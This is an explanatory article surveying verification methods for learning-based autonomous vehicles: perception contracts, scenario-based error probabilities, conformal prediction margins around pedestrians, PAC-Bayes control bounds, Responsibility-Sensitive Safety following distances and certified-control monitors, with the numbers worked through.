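Suppose a car is safe within 80 centimetres of the lane centre, and at each step the controller removes half of the estimated offset. If the car is 80 centimetres to the right and the network estimates that it is in the centre, the controller does nothing and the car stays just inside the limit. If the network estimates that it is 10 centimetres to the left, the controller moves it 5 centimetres further right and out of the safe region. At this edge, the estimate can therefore be at most 80 centimetres too far left. In the centre, an error of up to 160 centimetres is tolerable because the controller moves the car by only half the error. A contract can set a different error limit for each state, so it doesn't have to apply the strictest limit everywhere.

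This proof uses distances rather than pixels, so it works for a perception network of any size. Nobody can prove conformance, since a proof would again need the set of all images. Researchers instead check it on data for which they know the car's true state. If the check fails, they can narrow the operating domain and try again. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies this procedure to automated aircraft landing. According to Mitra and colleagues, it yielded safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle.

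In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) show that driving can become unsafe when conformance fails. They simulated one car following another in CARLA, using all 54 combinations of three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 drives were safe with perfect estimates, but only the nine under clear skies were safe when the estimates came from LaneNet and an object detector. The other 45, in conditions such as fog, rain and darkness, ended in a collision or a lane departure.

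The researchers then added a network that turned each estimate into a set of possible true states, and made the controller act on the riskiest one. With this change, 33 of the 45 drives succeeded, taking only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect estimates. In the other 12, the true state fell outside the set at some point. Nine of these failures occurred with the same steering controller, and none occurred with another. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used similar sets to land a quadcopter safely where a controller without them failed.

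In Miao and colleagues' test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but their theorem requires 100%. At ten estimates per second, that would mean almost one miss every second, and the 91.2% figure does not show how many drives will end safely. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* raises this as a general objection to such methods, because a probability that the description of perception is right does not translate into a probability that the whole system is safe.

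### Error rates for each scenario

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates the second probability directly. Its camera example is an aircraft on a taxiway. TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system, estimates from an image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. The researchers divided the offset into five ranges and the heading into three, then counted how often TaxiNet estimated each combination of ranges for each true combination.

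TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones, so the two groups were counted separately. For dark images taken slightly to one side of the centreline with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, it gave the correct answer 125 times and put the aircraft on the centreline, pointing to one side, 765 times.

Dividing the counts by their totals gives error probabilities. Combining these with a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion gives the chance of moving from any state to any other in one step. Multiplying these one-step probabilities repeatedly gives the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline, or turns more than 35° from it, within a given time. The table shows the worst case over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline, pointing straight.

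| Light in the first and last 20 steps | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark data pooled | 30.7% |

Pooling the data would have overstated the risk tenfold in bright light and greatly understated it in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for sequences of scenarios that are not known in advance. Suppose that each scenario, from certain starting conditions, has an error probability of at most ε, and that an aircraft that has not failed ends each scenario in conditions that suit the next. Then the error probability over k scenarios in any order is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For bright scenarios alone, they prove this with ε = 0.01, which gives at most 9.6% after ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they use ε = 0.306, which gives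 a bound of 97% after ten scenarios, too high to be useful.

The model draws a new perception error at every step, based only on the light and the aircraft's current state. Real camera frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so a wrong answer is likely to repeat. With a 10% error rate, the probability of five wrong answers in a row is 1 in 100,000 if errors are independent, but up to 1 in 10 if they persist. Watson and colleagues advise taking their probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are simplified.

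### A surrogate for a whole driving system

In *QUANTIVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) treat the entire driving system as a black box. They tested Interfuser, which ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard, in nine traffic situations, such as a car braking ahead or a pedestrian crossing. Up to 12 parameters define each situation. Eight describe the weather and the position of the sun, and the others include the speed and distance of the other road user. A simulated drive is safe if Interfuser's car always stays at least 20 centimetres from all other road users.

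The method, QuantiVA, has three main steps:

1. Train a small neural network, the surrogate, to predict the smallest distance in a drive from the parameters.
2. Run n new simulations with random parameters and record λ, the surrogate's largest error.
3. Use a verifier to check that the surrogate's prediction minus λ is at least 20 centimetres for every possible parameter setting.

The required number of simulations is n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1). Li and colleagues chose ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, so n is 1,582. If step 3 succeeds, then with 99.9% confidence Interfuser keeps its distance on at least 99% of parameter settings. If step 3 fails but none of the simulated drives was unsafe, the situation gets a weaker grade with the same two percentages. The zero-failure test would support those percentages after 688 drives without a failure, so the surrogate does not reduce the number of simulations needed,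 but it does map which parameter settings are dangerous.

Five of the nine situations received one of the two grades for at least part of their parameter range, and the other four contained unsafe drives. Li and colleagues then searched for failures in four of the five, spending up to 14 days on each. They found none in the two situations with the stronger grade across their whole range, and six among 3,150 drives in one of the other two. The certificate allows failures on 1% of settings, so these six do not contradict it.

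The certificate also does not account for bad driving that keeps the car away from others. In one pedestrian-crossing situation that received a grade, Interfuser detected a red light that did not exist and stopped in the middle of the road.

### Low sun and worn lane lines

If the data contain no images in which low sun blinds the camera or the lane line has worn away, the generator in Ma and colleagues' method is unlikely to produce such images for any values of its ten numbers. Their assumption would then probably fail, and the theorem would no longer apply, even if the verifier had proved all 2,000 starts safe. Their check would not reveal the problem if the test images came from the same collection.

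A perception contract works somewhat better because it limits the error in the network's estimate of the car's position, rather than the images the camera may receive. The proof holds even under glare that nobody foresaw, as long as the error stays within the limit. If the network mistakes a crack in the asphalt for the worn line, the error may exceed the limit. The car cannot directly measure the error, because that would require knowing its true position.

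Watson and colleagues' method needs a separate table of error counts for glare. Without one, an operator might classify a blinding low sun as "bright" and rely on the 3% figure, which would then have no basis. The explicit list of scenarios at least makes it easy to notice that glare is missing.

QuantiVA varies the height and direction of the sun, so its simulations include low sun as CARLA renders it. If real glare affects a camera more severely than simulated glare, the certificate doesn't cover it. The parameters don't include wear on the lane markings. Li and colleagues state that their method cannot be applied directly to real roads, because a list of parameters cannot fully describe them and nobody can sample real conditions uniformly.

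More real images would help, but they are expensive. A simulator supplies the car's exact position with every image, but on a real road somebody has to measure it. Mitra and colleagues conclude that guarantees built on such data hold only within a narrow operating domain. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues propose a guarantee that adjusts to the conditions the system meets in use. They have tested it on an artificial example and a standard problem in which a car has to climb a hill.

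## Planning around other road users with conformal prediction

Even a car that knows where every road user is must predict where they will be a few seconds later. Developers usually train a neural network to make these predictions, but its output doesn't reliably indicate how wrong they may be. Conformal prediction uses the network's past errors to calculate a margin around a pedestrian's predicted position that will contain the true position with a chosen probability. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used such margins to steer a simulated robot and a simulated car among pedestrians.

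### A margin from 99 past errors

Suppose a network has predicted where each of 99 pedestrians would be one second later, and developers have measured how far off each prediction was. They left these pedestrians out of the training data, because errors on training data tend to be too small. They take the 95th smallest error, say 0.8 metres. The next pedestrian will then be within 0.8 metres of the predicted position with at least 95% probability.

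To see why, we can imagine ranking the next pedestrian's error, still unknown, together with the 99 past errors. If nothing sets the new pedestrian apart from the old ones, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. It is no larger than the 95th smallest past error exactly when it ranks among the lowest 95 of the 100. Ignoring ties, this has probability 95/100.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network, but a bad network gets a wide margin. For K past errors and an allowed miss rate δ, the margin is the p-th smallest error, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. If p is larger than K, no finite margin is enough, so the method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ past errors, which is 19 for δ = 5%.

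The condition that nothing sets the new case apart is called exchangeability. It means that reordering the 100 errors does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source satisfy it, but successive moments of a single walk generally do not, because errors tend to persist, as they do between camera frames. The unit of data therefore has to be a whole walk or drive. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026), for example, takes only one planning decision from each of 300 recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

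### Twenty steps and at least 399 trajectories

A planner has to keep clear of people at every step of its plan. Suppose it looks 20 steps ahead and, at each step, uses a margin that covers a pedestrian's true position 95% of the time. If the misses at different steps fall on different pedestrians, the chance of a miss at some step could be as high as 20 × 5%, or 100%.

The union bound deals with this, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are related. To keep the total at 5%, developers allow each of the 20 steps a miss rate of 0.25%. This raises the minimum number of past trajectories to 0.9975/0.0025, or 399. With exactly 399, the margin at each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so one pedestrian's unusual path can determine it.

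The planner adds this margin to the safety distance. If the car must stay 0.5 metres from people and the margin is 0.8 metres, the plan keeps 1.3 metres from the predicted position. A pedestrian who is up to 0.8 metres from that position is still at least 0.5 metres from the car. After each step, the planner gets new predictions and plans again. The proof for this replanning version assumes that all the one-step-ahead prediction errors stay within their margins and that the planner always finds a plan that respects the margins. In a dense crowd there may be no such plan, in which case the car freezes.

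### The robot and the intersection

In the first experiment by Lindemann and colleagues, a robot moved among three simulated pedestrians for 20 steps of an eighth of a second. The researchers used 2,000 trajectories to train the prediction network, 2,000 to calculate the margins and 500 to test them. With 2,000 errors and an allowance of 0.25%, the margin at each step is the fifth-largest error.

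All 20 predictions made at the start stayed within their margins in 498 of the 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed 95%. The union bound probably explains much of the excess. A pedestrian who strays from the prediction at one step has usually strayed at the next step too, but the bound counts these as separate failures, which makes the margins wider than necessary.

In the second experiment, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the CARLA simulator, replanning twice a second for 30 seconds. The researchers calculated the margins from 1,500 trajectories. One-step prediction errors stayed within them 99.985% of the time, above the guaranteed 99.83%, and the car violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs.

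This is a good result, but the car did not drive exactly as the theorem requires:

- A 30-second drive has 60 steps, and the researchers divided the 5% by only 30 because they had limited data. Over a whole drive, the union bound therefore allows a 10% chance of a miss.
- For each look-ahead time, they used the smallest of the margins they had calculated for different moments of the drive.
- They let the planner cut into the margin when it could not find a permitted plan, since their model of the car differed from CARLA's.

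The 100 runs also used pedestrian trajectories collected beforehand, so these pedestrians apparently could not react to the car.

### Coverage on average and in one dangerous situation

Coverage is the share of cases where the true position falls within the margin. The guaranteed 95% is an average in two respects, and both matter for safety.

The guarantee averages over all the data sets that developers might have collected, but they collect only one. If the 99 pedestrians in it happened to be unusually predictable, the margin will be too narrow on every later drive. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), gives the distribution of a finished margin's true coverage. For 99 errors and a 95% target, it is a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5. The true coverage is then below 95% for about 44% of data sets and below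 90% for about 2.5%.

Recorded traffic shows the same effect. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports results from 1,000 random splits of nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, into calibration and test data. The standard method met its 90% target on average, but in only 55.4% of the individual splits.

Developers can ask for a second level of assurance, such as 95% confidence that the finished margin covers at least 95% of cases. The simplest correction in the survey needs about 640 past errors to provide this. An exact calculation, which uses the zero-failure formula again, needs only 59 if the margin is set to the largest past error.

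The guarantee also averages over situations. Suppose 960 out of 1,000 pedestrians cross steadily and end up within half a metre of the prediction, while the other 40 are children who run out between parked cars and end up three metres from it. A half-metre margin covers 96% of the pedestrians but none of these children. More data of the same kind would not change this, because the margin already meets its target. Misses tend to be concentrated in rare, hard-to-predict situations, which are often dangerous.

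Lindemann and colleagues explain in their survey that no method can guarantee 95% coverage in every individual situation without further assumptions. Developers can, however, calculate a separate margin for each type of situation. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports coverage separately for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving. Each type needs its own data, so a 20-step margin for children running into the road would require at least 399 recordings of children doing so, and its coverage would still be an average over such cases.

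Another option is to train a second network to estimate how large each error will be, and to widen or narrow the margin accordingly. The children in the example would get a wider margin if this network predicted large errors for them. Otherwise they would still be outside the margin, even though the overall 95% coverage would hold.

### When the car changes how people move

The derivation requires pedestrians to move during deployment as they did in the calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's behavior does not change the distribution of pedestrians' movements. They consider this approximately true when the car drives conservatively.

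Using the margin can undermine the assumption that past prediction errors represent future ones. Suppose developers record pedestrians around a slow car that keeps its distance. The predictions are accurate, so the margin is small, and the planner uses it to drive faster and pass closer. Some people now jump back or hesitate, which they never did around the slow car, so the old errors no longer represent the new ones. Developers can collect new data around the faster car, but these give a different margin, which changes how the planner drives and makes the new data out of date as well.

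Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated one car and one pedestrian who shies away from it. The pedestrian veers away at 0.5 units per second, equal to their walking speed, when the car is one unit away, but at only 0.1 units per second when it is three units away. The researchers deliberately chose a predictor that ignores this reaction. Using data from pedestrians who did not react, they calculated a margin of about 0.54 units for a target coverage of 90%. When the pedestrians did react, coverage fell to nearly zero.

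A pedestrian can leave the margin without being hit. Many of the misses in this simulation may have been harmless because the simulated pedestrians move away from the car. Real pedestrians can also freeze, or step forward because they think the car is yielding.

The effect can also be small. In a second simulation, the researchers flew one drone among five others, and every method they compared avoided all collisions. They attribute this to the other drones' training, in which all the drones learned together to avoid each other.

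This kind of shift is hard to detect in recorded traffic because the people in a dataset such as nuScenes reacted to the car that was there and cannot react to a new planner that passes half a metre closer. The shift also occurs without pedestrians. Imitation-trained cars cause it when they drift off the expert's path, and *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) shows it in a simulated exoskeleton joint.

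### Adjusting the margin while driving

One reply is to correct the margin continuously, as in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022). The planner keeps a working miss allowance, which starts at 5%, and updates it after every prediction:

new allowance = old allowance + γ × (0.05 − m)

Here m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the margin adapts. With γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the allowance by 4.75 percentage points, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.25 points. Nineteen successes therefore cancel one miss, and the allowance can settle only if 5% of predictions miss. The method works however people behave, including when they react to the car.

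The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a planner could miss at every busy crossing and make up for it on empty streets. The planner also widens its margin only after somebody has left it. Two misses in a row take the allowed miss rate from 5% to 0.25% and then to −4.5%. A negative rate requires an infinite margin, and the long-run guarantee relies on the planner respecting that margin, which a car with pedestrians around it cannot do.

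Feedback also arrives late, since nobody can check a four-second forecast until four seconds have passed. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots in crowds, therefore adjusts the margin separately for each look-ahead time. It compares each delayed error with the margin in effect when the robot made the forecast.

### Allowing for a bounded shift

Developers can instead widen the margin in advance. If they know that no event's probability differs by more than two percentage points between calibration and use, they can choose a margin that covers 97% of the calibration cases, and it will cover at least 95% of cases in use. With 20 steps, the allowance for each step is then 3%/20, or 0.15%, and the minimum number of trajectories rises from 399 to 666.

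The survey gives a more general version for several ways of measuring shift, all of which require someone to supply a limit on the shift. In this example, a possible shift of five percentage points would use up the 5% allowance, and no finite margin would be enough. In the car-and-pedestrian simulation, coverage fell from a 90% target to almost nothing, a far larger shift than such a margin can absorb.

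If developers know how the mix of situations has changed, they can do better by giving more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* also describes calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns. A method that allowed for this change averaged 90.5% coverage, against a target of 90%. But weighting assumes that people still behave the same way in any given situation, which is not true if the car provokes new reactions.

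### Recalibrating for each new plan

In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to anticipate how people will react to the robot. The robot first makes a plan as if its predictions of people's movements were exact. It then simulates a crowd reacting to this plan, calculates margins from the prediction errors in the simulation, and plans again with these margins. It can repeat this several times before moving.

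The method was tested in 100 simulated runs through a crowd of ten people. Coverage means that a person stays within the margins for the next five steps, or 1.25 seconds. Each step allows a 5% chance that the person leaves the margin, so the guaranteed minimum coverage over five steps is 75%.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached the goal without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins from a crowd without a robot | 85% | 99 of 100 | 11.4 s |
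| Online adjustment, based on the worst prediction | 91% | 98 of 100 | 11.7 s |
| Simulated reactions, three cycles | 93% | 98 of 100 | 11.1 s |
| Collision avoidance without predictions | – | 99 of 100 | 17.5 s |

Simulating the crowd's reactions to the robot clearly improved coverage but showed no sign of reducing collisions. Even with margins computed from a crowd without a robot, coverage stayed above the 75% minimum, because the union bound made those margins conservative enough to offset the shift in the crowd's behavior.

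The 75% guarantee applies to each person separately. The theorem about collisions with anyone in the crowd adds up the 5% allowances for ten people over five steps, which gives a probability limit of 10 × 5 × 5%, or 250%, and so guarantees nothing. Lindemann and colleagues use the largest error among all the pedestrians in a scene, so they don't have to multiply by the number of people.

The main limitation of this approach is that the simulated people must react like real ones. In the experiment, the same algorithm moved both the simulated crowd and the test crowd, so the robot had a nearly perfect simulator. Huang and colleagues expect a gap between simulated and real people, and leave tests with real people to future work. Their theorem also holds only if the cycle converges, so that the last change of plan no longer changes how people move.

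Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues don't need convergence for their safety guarantee. They start with a margin wide enough to be safe, drive with it many times, and calculate a new margin from the resulting data. Because a smaller margin changes how the car drives and therefore how other road users react, they add an allowance proportional to the change in the margin before adopting the new one.

The drone simulation shows the arithmetic. The first margin was 8 metres, and the data collected with it called for only 1.31 metres. The researchers assumed that changing the margin by one metre changes the other drones' positions by at most κ = 0.6 metres. The next margin r then has to satisfy

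r ≥ 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − r),

and the smallest solution is 3.82 metres. After five updates the margin was about 1 metre. In the car-and-pedestrian simulation, the same approach settled at about 0.78 units and kept coverage at the 90% target throughout. Recalibrating without the extra allowance let coverage drop to nearly zero in the early rounds.

For this guarantee to hold, developers need a safe margin to start from, and the car has to drive unchanged for a whole round of data collection, which took 1,000 runs in the pedestrian simulation. Each round has a 5% chance of producing a misleading margin. If these errors were independent, the chance of getting at least one in 20 rounds could be as high as 64%.

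The value of κ is probably the weakest point, because it relies on people's movements changing gradually as the car's driving changes. A pedestrian at the kerb either waits or crosses, and a slightly slower car can change that decision. The paths for waiting and crossing soon lie several metres apart, so a realistic κ could be very large, but the formula works only for κ below 1. Developers could estimate κ from data, but a cautious car collects little evidence of how people respond to assertive driving. Lippi describes a similar problem, in which a controller that keeps a system steady gets too little varied data to learn how the system behaves.

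### Bounds on the average cost of a controller

While conformal prediction puts a margin around other people's movements, PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to the controller itself. Developers choose a probability distribution over possible controllers, called the prior, before seeing any data. They then use data to shift it towards controllers that perform well, and draw a controller at random from the resulting distribution for each run. The bound limits the average loss of these controllers in new conditions. Developers can compute a valid bound from the same data they used to shift the distribution, whereas the conformal margins above need separate calibration data.

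Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, extend such a bound to conditions that differ from those in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost in use ≤ average cost in training + ρL + √(2σ²(D + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)).

The last term covers the uncertainty from having only n training samples. It grows with σ², which describes how much the cost varies, and with D, which measures how far the developers moved from the prior. The new term is ρL, where the radius ρ limits the shift, measured as the average distance the training disturbances would have to move to match those met in use. L is the controllers' average sensitivity, or how much the cost can rise per unit of change in the disturbance. Minimising the whole bound therefore favours controllers that react less strongly to unexpected disturbances.

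The experiment used a simple simulated system with a position and a velocity, over ten steps. The radius ρ was 0.08, nearly as large as a typical disturbance in the training data (about 0.09). Under a shift within this radius, the actual cost exceeded the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound for every amount of training data tested. The new bound held, and the controllers trained with it also had lower costs.

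A bound on average cost gives only a loose bound on the chance of a collision, which is what a road user would want to know. For example, if the average cost is at most 2 and a collision has a cost of at least 20, the chance of a collision is at most 10%. The worked-out version also covers only linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and pedestrians don't behave like that.

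Developers again have to choose the radius themselves. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, propose a way to derive it. They add a low-level controller that counteracts disturbances and errors in the vehicle model, and calculate how far the vehicle's states can still deviate from the intended ones. This helps with wind or worn tyres. But when people react to the car, the size of the shift depends on the chosen controller, so developers would need to know how people respond to that controller before they could set the radius.

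## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and monitors that override a learned driver

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a controller during operation and can override it. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller is complex, and a second controller, based on the older and simpler 747, keeps the aircraft within the range of flight that the 747's design allowed. If a car had a similar monitor, developers would not have to prove anything about the neural network that drives, as long as the monitor reliably blocked its dangerous commands.

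The best-known rules for such a monitor are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the rules, which limit how a car may accelerate, brake and move sideways. They work with any planner, including one that uses machine learning to choose between manoeuvres. Mobileye describes RSS as a "safety envelope" that rejects proposed actions that could lead to a dangerous situation.

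RSS sets a car's distance from other road users based on the worst thing they can do within fixed limits, so the distance doesn't depend on predicting their behavior. A planner with conformal margins uses such predictions and requires an estimate of how wrong they usually are.

### The minimum following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, and the front car suddenly brakes. The rear car needs a moment to react and may even be speeding up during that moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it can still stop in time if the gap at the start is larger than

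d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead),

or zero if this is negative. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the response time before the rear car starts to brake
- a, the hardest the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b_own, the weakest braking the rear car applies after the response time
- b_lead, the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car

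The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap needed because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

In this example, both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The rear car can brake at 4 m/s² on a dry road but only at 3 m/s² on a wet one.

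| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 73.5 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 25 m | 25 m |
| Minimum gap | 40.4 m | 58.8 m |

If the software still assumes braking of 4 m/s² when the tyres can only manage 3 m/s² on the wet road, it will allow a gap of 40.4 metres. If the front car then makes an emergency stop, the rear car will hit it at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h).

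The proof compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough because the rear car brakes more weakly than the front car. Once their speeds are equal, the front car slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the beginning or at the end.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a "proper response" to cover a whole drive. When the gap falls below the minimum, the car's acceleration during the response time may not exceed a. The car must then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. No rear-end collision can happen before the gap becomes unsafe, and the proper response prevents one afterwards. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes safe again, so the proof covers drives of any length, as a barrier certificate does.

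In traffic, the car works out its limits for each nearby road user separately and obeys the strictest. The rules must ensure that these limits never conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Not causing a collision

The proof guarantees that the car will not *cause* a collision, provided that its parameters and its perception of the road are right, but the car can still be in a collision that someone else causes. For example, a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with traffic on all sides, can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions, but human drivers don't always follow them.

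RSS builds on five rules:

1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on having priority if someone else fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless that would cause a different one.

The mathematical definitions of these rules also determine who is responsible for a crash. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, the car must stop. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

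In some crashes, no one is clearly at fault. For example, the car in front may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary vehicle. At 30 m/s, even with strong braking of 10 m/s², the car behind would need a gap of at least 45 metres to stop in time, and drivers on motorways often keep less. RSS therefore allows a shorter gap, on the assumption that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance. When that assumption fails, a car that followed every rule may still crash into the stationary vehicle.

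### Criticisms and replies

Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, argues that early critics misunderstood RSS when they said it protects manufacturers from liability more than it protects people from crashes. An RSS car may not hit a vehicle blocking the junction, even on a green light, and it may cross a solid line to avoid a collision. But it may not avoid one crash by causing another that seems less severe, because it cannot reliably judge severity.

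Shashua also reports that Mobileye compared RSS with a US government study of six million crashes. All 37 of the study's crash types, which cover 99.4% of those crashes, fitted the model, and Mobileye found no case where RSS assigned blame against common sense. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the rules to the regulator's scenarios. These results are reasonable evidence that RSS defines fault sensibly, but they do not show how many of the crashes an RSS car would have avoided, since that also depends on what its sensors would have detected.

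*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) criticized the mathematics, noting that Mobileye's proofs were manual and that some were only sketches. Writing out the definitions precisely revealed a few inconsistencies, and none of nine automatic verification tools could even express the problem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since filled part of this gap by using KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to prove that cars following the rules do not collide in the lengthwise direction.

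Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the distance formula can fail if the rear car has the better brakes. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car would come to rest well behind the front one. But the rear car is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake, and without a gap of about 1.9 metres it would hit the front car before either has stopped. Mobileye's proof assumes that the rear car brakes more weakly, but the formula is stated without that condition. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected version.

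They are more concerned that nobody knows the right parameter values. Grip depends on tyres, temperature, water and ice, and can differ between two wheel tracks in the same lane. Turning leaves less grip for braking. On a 6% descent, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s², which raises the dry-road gap from 40.4 to about 47.9 metres. If the front car hits a boulder that has fallen onto the road, it may stop almost instantly, and the car behind would then need a gap of about 65.4 metres.

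Assuming the worst value for every parameter isn't practical. Koopman and colleagues calculate that at 25 m/s, a car on ice following a car on a good surface needs a gap of more than half a kilometre. Other drivers would not accept such gaps on a warm summer day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set reasonable values. That would settle what a car may assume about other drivers, but the car would still have to find out how slippery the road is.

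Koopman and colleagues were not hostile outsiders. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and funded the research.

### The IEEE standard and use in cars

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. According to IEEE's working group, the standard sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers have to consider in their safety models for various traffic scenarios. It also applies to safety models other than RSS. A 2024 guide, IEEE 3321, helps developers decide which assumptions apply and how to find and validate values for them. The working group has completed an amendment to IEEE 2846.

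The standard excludes errors of perception and prediction, and IEEE says it does not guarantee the overall system's safety. A developer could therefore consider every listed assumption about how hard the front car might brake and still sell a car that sometimes fails to detect the front car. Companies other than Mobileye also helped lead the work on the standard. IEEE (2022) reported that Weast chaired the working group for over two years, and that people from Waymo and Uber then took over as acting chair and secretary.

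In 2019, Koopman and colleagues wrote that Intel and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet of fully automated vehicles, and that it was also suitable for driver assistance. Mobileye now presents RSS as crucial to deploying self-driving cars at scale. Neither statement gives the parameter values used in any car on sale, or how often the rules override the planner. A buyer would need both to work out what the proof means for that car.

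### Evidence that a 32-line program can check

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions, and intervenes only when necessary. The last requirement is demanding because even rare false alarms add up. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks would brake unnecessarily about every three hours.

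They argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot prevent most collisions, avoid false alarms and be simple enough to verify all at once. To do the first two, it has to recognise what is on the road, which takes perception software too complex to verify. An RSS monitor has this problem because it relies on the car's full perception system. Automatic emergency braking is simpler but may brake too late.

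Their alternative, certified control, makes the main controller prove its case. Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one, and in the same way a small program can check evidence that only a complex program could have put together. Their main example uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Before the car continues along its lane, three things happen:

1. The lidar unit signs each reading cryptographically, so that the controller can select readings but not alter them.
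2. The controller selects readings that cover the lane ahead and leaves out those it attributes to snowflakes.
3. The monitor checks that every selected reading is at least a stopping distance away, that the readings reach all edges of the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring readings is too wide.

A beam that reaches a distant surface has hit nothing on the way, so any object within the stopping distance must be small enough to fit between the beams. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and discards the readings from it, this leaves a gap in the evidence, and the monitor blocks the action.

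The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 on the controller's side, mostly in two standard libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for rows of up to about 100 points. They tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted a clear path through the confetti. When the researchers made the controller wrongly filter out the cables, the monitor rejected its evidence.

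These tests show that the idea works but don't give a failure rate. The car also ran an earlier version of the code than the verified one. Signing was not yet in place, although timing tests suggest that it would take only 1.4 milliseconds for 100 readings. The guarantee covers only objects that exceed the permitted spacing in both width and height, so a tall, thin pole can go undetected. The monitor also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock. A car may enter a clear lane from a side road, which is one reason Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to the evidence.

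The main obstacle for learned drivers is that the controller must produce evidence that justifies its actions. An end-to-end network that turns camera images into a path does not produce this evidence. Developers would have to add a separate program to collect it, and the car would stop whenever that program failed, even if the path was safe.

### A learned filter tested by sampled runs

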